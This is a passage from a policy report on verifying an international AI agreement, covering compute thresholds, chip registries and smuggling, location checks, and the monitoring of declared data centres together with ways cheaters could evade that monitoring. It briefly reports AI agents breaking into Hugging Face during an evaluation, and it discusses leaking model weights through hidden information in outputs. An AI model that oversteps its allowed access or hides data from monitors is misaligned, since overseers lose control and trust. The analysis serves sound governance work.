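As a result, a capability trigger may come too late. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, its weights already exist, and Barnett points out that nobody has a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves more as it runs. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A late trigger could still work if the main danger came from public release, but it would work badly if the developer itself, or a thief, might misuse the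 model.

Inspectors would also have trouble measuring capabilities. They can record test scores, but they need to know that they are testing the right model and that the scores don't understate what it can do. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this with inspections of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which had identical first stages, though only the SS-20 was banned. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by their neutron readings, but a model's weights and code give off no comparable signal.

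Some American proposals apply the trigger to AI that does AI research, because it could speed up the development of all other AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose defining in advance how much automation of this research poses severe risks. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing development would outweigh the drawbacks. ARI (2026), an American policy group, wants frontier developers to report confidentially on automated research every quarter and on important changes within four business days. A government could require such reports now and learn which figures are useful before agreeing to any international limit.

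Compute and capability rules work better together. A compute threshold can identify a run before it starts, and the results of tests on the partly trained model can then determine whether the run continues. The draft halt agreement allows such tests in its middle band. Rivals would still have to agree on what counts as a dangerous result, which will be harder than agreeing on a compute threshold.

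### Systems in use and systems in testing

A rule could instead apply when a company offers a model to customers. Inspectors could test the public version, examine the controls on who may use it, and read reports of misuse. Supporters of regulating uses argue that this approach leaves developers free to experiment (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Supporters of regulating models reply that theirs leaves users free and puts the burden on developers. The Carnegie Endowment adds that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so. Rules on uses would also be harder for an international agency to enforce, because it could supervise ten developers but not every hospital and bank that bought their products.

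Belfield suggests a "release gate", at which regulators would decide, after independent tests, whether to authorise a risky model. The gate would not cover what happens before release.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation. OpenAI could have complied with a release gate, a training threshold and a chip count while this happened. The release gate would not have applied during an evaluation. The training threshold might have required OpenAI to declare the run that produced the model, but not the later test. A perfect chip count would have found no chips missing.

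A rule that covered such cases would have to apply to testing and internal use. Developers could declare certain tests in advance, such as those in which a model attempts cyberattacks. Inspectors could check whether the test environment had an outside connection and whether the developer kept complete logs. The agency would have to be selective, because Anthropic's search for break-ins alone covered more than 141,000 test runs. ARI proposes a similar scope for American law. Its rules would apply to a handful of developers that had trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. If other safeguards failed, the government could ask a court to halt development, internal use or outside use.

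The breach is a reason to widen the rule, but not necessarily to limit training more strictly. If poor containment caused it, as LeCun argues about these incidents in general, inspecting test environments would address the cause more directly than capping model size.

### Research

Research is the hardest of these activities to inspect, since a better training method can begin as a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head. The draft halt agreement would still restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable, makes training much cheaper or helps developers train outside monitored sites. It would also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips. The agreement's technical body would decide whether to ban each restricted activity or allow it under monitoring.

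Inspectors would interview researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Inspectors might notice if a famous researcher disappeared into a government laboratory, but would be much less likely to notice if a talented student did. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research.

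American law has a precedent for such secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even in a private company. The courts have never settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, and a similar rule for AI would affect far more people. Governments may well decide that these drawbacks are too great. If they leave research unrestricted, they will have to lower their compute thresholds more often.

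### Changing a threshold without a new treaty

A treaty can state its purpose in the main text and put the numbers in an annex that members can change more easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has a simpler procedure for technical changes than for amendments. Adding the Novichok agents through that procedure still took 27 months, which would be too slow for updating a compute threshold.

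The draft halt agreement allows faster changes. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. A government would have a strong incentive to block a change if one of its companies was about to benefit from the old limit.

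Negotiators could weaken that veto by making reductions automatic. For example, the threshold could fall to a third of its value each year unless the board voted to keep it, so a deadlock would leave the stricter rule in place. The technical body could check whether that rate was right by testing models from the middle band, which the draft allows. If models trained with the same number of FLOP did much better each year, the threshold would be falling too slowly.

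Each cut to the threshold would also mean more work for inspectors. After two years at that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵. About 11,000 hidden H100s could then reach it in 29 days, whereas reaching the original threshold in that time took 100,000. The agency would have to find much smaller groups of chips, so a schedule of cuts needs a matching schedule of budget increases. Moore's account of the IAEA suggests that the added expense alone will lead members to resist the cuts.

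The annex should also cover runs in progress. Developers will want permission to finish a run that was legal when they started it. Granting this would encourage them to start large runs just before each cut, so the agency might allow it only for runs declared several months in advance.

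## Accounting for AI chips and finding undeclared sites

A FLOP threshold is useful only if the agency knows roughly how many chips each member has. A country with 100,000 H100s missing from the agency's records could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month, even if every declared data centre kept to the rules. The agency therefore has to track the chips in its records and search for any others.

Scher and Thiergart would first establish a baseline by having owners report their AI chips and inspectors count them. Cameras or remote checks would then confirm that the chips had not been moved. New chips would be recorded at the factory.

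### From factory to disposal

Belfield proposes a registry that follows each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction. Each chip would have a unique identity number, and every company that sold or resold it would report the transfer. He thinks the registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Later owners are harder to track. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Dell or from resellers. Only a few large distributors supply the resellers, but the resellers are small, numerous and spread around the world.

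The table below shows roughly how a full registry would work. In it, attestation means a cryptographically signed report from a chip about its identity, state or the software it runs.

| Stage | What the registry records | How an inspector can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Identity number, model and maker | Compare the entries with the factory's output |
| Sale | Seller, buyer and identity numbers | Read the purchase order, invoice and export licence |
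| Shipping | Sender, carrier and destination | Match the carrier's tracking data with the receiving warehouse's log |
| Installation | Owner, site and server | Count chips, read serial numbers and request attestation |
| Repair or resale | New holder or location | Examine the repair record or the chip |
| Disposal | Date and method | Watch the destruction or keep the chip |

A chip's chain of custody is its sequence of holders. Under Belfield's plan, if a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible, so each company has a reason to check its buyer. Under current American law, by contrast, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, because companies can forge papers or hide the real buyer behind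 a shell company.

Physical audits are stronger, but inspectors have to do more than read labels. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), a Brazilian news report, prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Avellar and Grunewald write that the defendants allegedly fooled inspectors by setting out non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. No court had ruled on these allegations when Exame reported the case. Inspectors can guard against such tricks by switching the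 equipment on and requesting attestation from a sample of chips.

An agency could also ask the owner to send in a particular chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US government pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard for an owner to retrieve a chip from another country in time. An international agency could use regional offices instead, and lend the owner a replacement while it examined the chip.

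The agency should also collect failed chips or watch their destruction, because a government could falsely report working chips as scrap and keep using them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, owners of ten million chips would replace 45,000 a year. A government could use 45,000 working H100s to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two months.

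### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing or altered, and inspectors check *n* chips, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of chips is bad, the probability that n random checks all land on good chips is (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of chips are bad, the chance that 300 checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3 ÷ f checks, so a diversion one-tenth the size takes ten times as many. The next table assumes a registry of ten million H100s.

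| Share missing | Chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Time for the missing chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 | 29 days |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 | 290 days |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |

If the treaty's limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the agency can probably ignore the last row. If the limit is 10²⁴, a thousand chips can reach it in 29 days, and the agency would need about 30,000 checks.

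The formula assumes that a check always exposes a bad chip. If inspectors mistake a good replica for a real chip half the time, they need about 600 checks instead of 300 to find a 1% diversion. The formula also assumes that they choose chips at random from the whole registry. Suppose the ten million chips sit in 500 data centres of equal size, and a government has emptied five of them. An agency that saves on travel by visiting three data centres and checking 100 chips at each has only a 3% chance of visiting an empty one. Choosing 300 chips at random from the registry would restore the 95% chance, but those chips would be in about 225 data centres.

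A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation. If the registry is a year behind on repairs, 0.45% of its entries could be wrong, and a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about three times in four. The agency would need to investigate each case before accusing anyone.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Remote checks would let the agency test chips in hundreds of data centres without visiting them. In delay-based location verification, a landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a new random message. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

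Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance along the cable is:

(round-trip time − time the chip takes to reply) ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

If the signal travels through fibre, a round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip within about 100 km of the landmark. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a cautious agency would assume the chip could be up to 150 km away.

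In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 km, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. A slow reply is harder to interpret because, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out, congestion and indirect routes also cause delays. The paper suggests combining measurements from several landmarks.

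The method is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. A determined government might still manipulate the network or take over a landmark. The method works only after an owner has installed and connected a chip, so it would miss a theft during shipping.

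The 100 km figure is a best case, because the method's precision depends on how near the landmarks are. If the quickest reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within about 3,000 km of the landmark, too wide a range to distinguish Malaysia from southern China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion. They report that developers have already prototyped a rudimentary version of the method on Nvidia H100s.

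The chip's key is another weak point, because someone who extracted it could move the chip and leave a decoy to answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs between chips. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

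This is promising, but 24 chips are very few, and Tee and Happel have yet to show that the fingerprints survive ageing, transport and changes in temperature. The method could also confirm which chip replied but give little information about its location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation adds or removes 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km.

Location checks also conflict with the advice in the scientists' letter of October 2026 to disconnect AI models from outside networks if the models can carry out cyberattacks. Chips in an isolated data centre can't reply to a distant landmark. The agency would have to put a sealed landmark inside the building or send inspectors.

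### What Nvidia and Congress have done

Nvidia already has a product that locates chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes software that estimates which country a chip is in from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services. Nvidia launched it in May as Fleet Intelligence, a tool for managing large numbers of chips (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers install it themselves, and it can't switch a chip off. Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling while customers could decline it (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

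Nvidia then made enrolment harder to decline. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian news report, notes that Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained how it will verify locations during audits. The number of chips covered does not show how many diversions the system would catch.

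Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking through the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters of advanced AI chips use a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

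The industry is divided over whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia later made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which makes Foster's account more believable.

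The law could still turn out weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), whose author has no legal training, quotes the committee's version. Under that version, signal-delay checks are only one of several mechanisms the Commerce Department could choose. Another is "periodic" inspection, which need not be random or unannounced. The department would have up to a year to impose the first requirements. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which would be the most useful part of the law for an international agency, but it would not have to.

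The law would also cover only exported chips, but an AI agency's count would have to include chips inside the United States, where most frontier developers work. China would probably not accept location data from a service that Nvidia runs, so the agency would need its own landmarks.

### Chips that never enter the registry

Checking a random sample of registered chips can't reveal unregistered ones, some of which are smuggled. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives an early estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024. The estimate came from a model whose results ranged from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions. The centre's final report, published in June 2025, had a central estimate of 140,000. Grunewald estimated that smuggled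 chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI.

The alleged Super Micro scheme makes the lowest estimates hard to believe. Assuming $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, $510 million would have bought nearly 13,000 chips, and prosecutors say those servers reached China within weeks. US Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

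Chips made in Chinese factories would also be missing. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, shares Belfield's view that chip supply is easier to monitor than nuclear supply. That is probably still true of the most advanced chips, but less so of chips that are merely good enough. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

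A 910C's rated speed is about four-fifths of an H100's. Even 200,000 of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 18 days if they ran as efficiently as H100s, though they probably wouldn't. The production figures are a forecast and a plan from 2025, and actual output may have been quite different. Chinese factories are also still buying foreign equipment. Eastland reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Another measure attached to the defence bill would restrict such sales further.

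A treaty that included China would need inspectors at Chinese chip factories as well as TSMC's to compare the number of chips made with the number registered. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes such factory inspections among its ten methods.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Unregistered chips still need a building, electricity and staff. An H100 site uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling. The last column of this table gives a rough judgement of what might reveal a site of each size.

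| Hidden H100s | Power | American homes using as much | What might reveal the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | More than 100,000 | Satellite images, grid data, purchases, insiders |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | More than 10,000 | Purchases and insiders, or images if analysts know where to look |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | More than 1,000 | Insiders, perhaps purchases |
| 16 | 22 kW | About 18 | A tip from an insider |

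Newer chips do more work per watt, so a hidden site with the same computing power could be smaller. Brundage thinks an agency could keep track of the world's ten largest data centres, but that tracking the top 100 would be much harder, and the top 1,000 harder still.

Commercial satellite images can show details less than a metre across, enough to see cooling units and deliveries of equipment. Infrared images can show the heat that the computers give off. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states declare and to plan inspections. But a warm building with large fans could be an ordinary data centre, and a government could put the computers underground or hide the heat.

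Electricity use gives a rough limit on how much computing a site can do. Wasil and colleagues think such estimates may reveal only large violations. A 14 MW site could be mistaken for a factory, and one inside a power station might not appear in grid data. An agency could look for sites that use far more power than their stated business requires, then ask to visit.

Chip purchases leave records with customs offices, banks and suppliers. If a region imports many more chips than its declared data centres can hold, the difference needs an explanation. This method fails if the chips are made locally, and shell companies slow it down. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, an American research group, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025. At the H100 price Scher and colleagues use, that is only about 430 chips, though some were other models.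 Even very large purchases can take a long time to resolve. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities have investigated for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive says Nvidia has counted every chip.

Intelligence agencies can combine these clues with intercepted messages and human sources. Their record on nuclear sites is somewhat encouraging. Outsiders discovered Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and a reactor in Syria, before any of them had produced material for a bomb, though each had been under construction for at least a year. Once operating, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in only 290 days.

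Nobody can derive a reliable detection rate from these cases, because the sites that outsiders never found are missing from the record. Assumed rates can still show how the methods combine. If five independent methods each had a 20% chance of exposing a site in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In practice, the methods are not independent, since a site built inside a power station might escape both satellites and grid monitoring. The true figure for a careful government could be much lower.

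Whistleblowers can expose a site of any size, because even a small one needs people to run it. The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. According to Mangalorean, informants would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, and credible reports would lead to an investigation within 60 days. The bill would also bar employers from punishing informants. Wasil and colleagues cite a similar scheme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded $83 million to three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch.

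Such rewards work best against companies. A secret government project pays no fine that could fund a reward, and its staff may be unable to contact the agency safely. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with employees, so that speaking to an inspector doesn't single anyone out. The agency would also need its own money for rewards, and member states willing to take in informants and their families.

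## Checking what declared computers are used for

A government can also break the rules on computers that the agency already knows about. A data centre with 30,000 registered H100s looks the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could tell which by reading the developer's code, training data and model weights, but those are what a rival would most want to steal. The agency needs to learn whether a site followed the rules without learning much else about it.

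*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three checks on declared computers. An agency has to confirm that the declared work happened as the developer described it, that the work met the rules, and that the same computers did nothing else. A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest one.

### Saved training records

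The idea of checking a developer's training records in this way comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, who adapted it from research on proving who owns a model. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It works as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer keeps this snapshot. The chip records its hash, a short code that in practice only the same data can reproduce.
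2. The developer saves a transcript of each training run. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model at intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. The developer must produce a transcript that explains each one.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats short stretches of the training. Starting from one checkpoint and using the recorded data, it should arrive close to the next checkpoint. The match won't be exact, because the hardware introduces small errors.
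5. The same computer checks the transcript against the rules, such as a limit on FLOP or a ban on certain data, and gives the inspectors only the result.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times, because a developer that knew when one was due could load innocuous weights just beforehand. Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 H100s, which takes about 96 days, would produce about 290,000 snapshots.

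He estimates that an agency would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching any forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. This assumes the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the agency needs 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA has. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about ten times as many inspectors.

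The main weakness is that a developer might forge the transcript. Researchers have already fooled the original test for model ownership. A state would be even harder to catch, because it has the true transcript to work from and might spend more computing on the forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before a run starts, when they can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This doesn't easily work for reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts produce much of the data during the run. Two years after Shavit's paper, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting forged records as an unsolved problem.

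### Reports from the chips

A chip could instead issue a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. Two existing security features would together make this possible. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. Confidential Computing lets an agreed program process data that neither side can see, then signs the result. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of such certificates is already open source, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group.

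Attestation gives the clearest view of what a chip did, because every other method infers it from outside the chip. But a certificate for a declared job doesn't rule out a second job with no certificate. Ruling that out would require a chip that can't work without reporting, so the whole check depends on the chip's security.

Such features have a poor security record. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Baker and colleagues expect that well-resourced states could bypass the features in the current and next generation of AI chips.

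### Taps and limits on the network

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. Taps between individual chips would show the most, since the chips in a training run constantly exchange pieces of the model. But manufacturers would have to redesign some of the connecting hardware, which is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Developers would also have to leave this traffic unencrypted or share the keys.

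*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It builds partly on a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in which Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters" that record a cluster's traffic in a form the developer can't later change.

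All traffic would pass through a gateway that hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the agency. The developer would store the originals in case the agency asks for some of them. The gateway would also remove places where a developer could hide a message. For example, it would overwrite spare fields in each data packet with random numbers that both sides helped generate, and it would send packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry information.

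Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let the developer confirm that only hashes reach the agency. The agency can also use them to check the developer's equipment, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

The gateway can't stop a secret training run, but it makes the results harder to get out. Some could still leak, because a model's answers can carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word), even if the agency re-runs the answers to check them. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the site is fully busy and the developer controls every answer. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of the leak, and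 the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that apparently makes them repeatable with little loss of speed.

The design still has to be built and tested against attacks. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at the higher speed, but without the protections needed when the parties don't trust each other. A working gateway might also help with containment failures like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, because the agency would hold hashes of any traffic between a test and an outside company.

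A cruder option is to limit how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text answers but not the updates that chips exchange in training.

If each of those chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, at about 17 bits per token, the group needs a little over 4 megabits a second to send its answers. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, one full exchange of updates for a model with 100 billion weights takes about 44 hours at 16 bits per weight, and training needs thousands of exchanges. A developer could compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would not completely prevent training.

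The group could also train a model by itself. With 128 H100s, it would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴, so this method suits a high threshold much better than a low one. The method's great advantage is that inspectors don't need access to code and only have to check the cables and make sure nobody adds another.

### Reading the power supply

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the current dips briefly whenever the chip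 updates the weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training as inference. Their improved classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even with no examples of that disguise in its training data. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of weights. The classifier caught this 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and adding an extra rule raised the figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so they would also delay a cheater.

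Rahman and Tajdari had earlier reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip using the chips' own readings, such as power and temperature, but accuracy was only 43% against the best disguise. A developer could also fake those readings, because its own software reports them.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

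One false alarm is a good result for a single chip, but if 100,000 chips raised alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns across many chips. The experiment did not test this approach. It used one H200 chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models.

The method is also easy to sabotage while inspectors are recording the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the detector missed one disguise completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to watch the recording closely and later run test jobs that resemble the best disguises. Plain training would not reveal the sabotage, because it still set off the alarm. Inspectors would also need recordings from several days. With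 only a few minutes recorded on one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days.

Baker and colleagues class such recognition as a supplement, because a treaty may permit one training run and forbid another. An agency would also like to use the power supply to measure how much work a chip did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to exclude. The limit set by energy is:

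hidden operations = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The uncertainty is large because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the developer controls. A developer can do its declared work with little energy, claim that it took more, and use the difference to run a secret job. The secret job also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

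They measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. The table applies their results to a site with 30,000 H100s, so its figures are only a rough guide. It also assumes that every hidden operation is useful for training, so real runs would take longer.

| What the agency has | Hidden work, as a share of peak capacity | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter only, worst case | 116% | 33 days | 8 hours |
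| Power meter only, against a cheating schedule they worked out | At least 41% | 94 days or less | 23 hours or less |
| Power meter, re-running of declared work, and the strictest other limits | 5.9% | 1.8 years | 6.5 days |

The worst case exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a shorter, faster number format than the declared work. A power meter alone is therefore of little use for counting operations. Combined with re-running the declared work and strict rules on how the chips operate, it could rule out a secret frontier-scale run at this site for more than a year, but it could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

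### Trusted clusters and guarantee hardware

Several of these methods need a trusted cluster, a small group of computers where the agency can re-run sampled work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agency supply and operate the computers in an inner room, while people the developer trusts guard the outer room and control what leaves.

The agency may not want to use the developer's type of chip, in case the maker has hidden something in it. It could instead have the developer convert the code to run on a chip the agency trusts. Imitating the original chip in software would be more exact but would take about 10,000 times as much computing, according to a specialist interviewed for the paper, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

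Some researchers propose attaching the checking equipment to the AI chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside the chip in a sealed enclosure. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the AI chip may contact. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor could destroy the AI chip.

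A FlexHEG could also block forbidden work. That would prevent some violations, but whoever controlled the permissions could shut down a rival's data centres. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown. A device that only reports will probably be much easier for governments to accept.

### One training run under several checks

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model for 48 days on 30,000 H100s, using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and then served customers with the same chips for another 48 days. In fact, it trained for all 96 days and used 10²⁶ FLOP. A second developer truthfully declares a 10²⁶ FLOP run but gives a tenth of its chips' time to a secret training job.

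The table shows what each check would probably find if it worked as its designers intend.

| Check | Understated run | Hidden second job |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the chips | Nothing wrong | Nothing wrong |
| Re-running samples of the declared training | Nothing wrong, because that part of the record is true | Nothing wrong |
| Weight snapshots | Snapshots from the last 48 days don't match the declared model | About a tenth of the snapshots match no declared model |
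| Current probes | Training at times declared as inference | Probably nothing, because the permitted work includes training |
| Energy accounting | Unclear, because inference uses power too | Nothing certain |
| Network gateway | Too few answers to customers, or answers that the trusted cluster can't reproduce | Nothing, unless the developer tries to move the secret model out |

There are several ways to catch the first developer but far fewer to catch the second. The second developer's declared run would take about 107 days rather than 96, but the developer could blame the delay on faulty hardware. Energy accounting would not settle the matter either. If the chips run at 40% of peak speed, the secret job uses about 4% of the site's peak capacity, less than a power meter can rule out even under the strictest conditions. A probe that accepts the declared training may also accept the secret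 training. Kimpson found that a detector could no longer identify one kind of training once similar training made up 7% of the recordings that defined normal activity for it.

Snapshots would give inspectors the best chance of finding the second job. If the job ran on every chip for a tenth of the time, a chip picked at random would have about a two-in-three chance of holding at least one incriminating snapshot, and checking ten chips would almost certainly reveal one. If the developer instead ran the job on 3,000 dedicated chips, inspectors would need to examine about 30 chips at random for a 95% chance of including one of the 3,000. But snapshots depend on the chips' built-in software, which a state is likely to attack first.

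### How the methods compare

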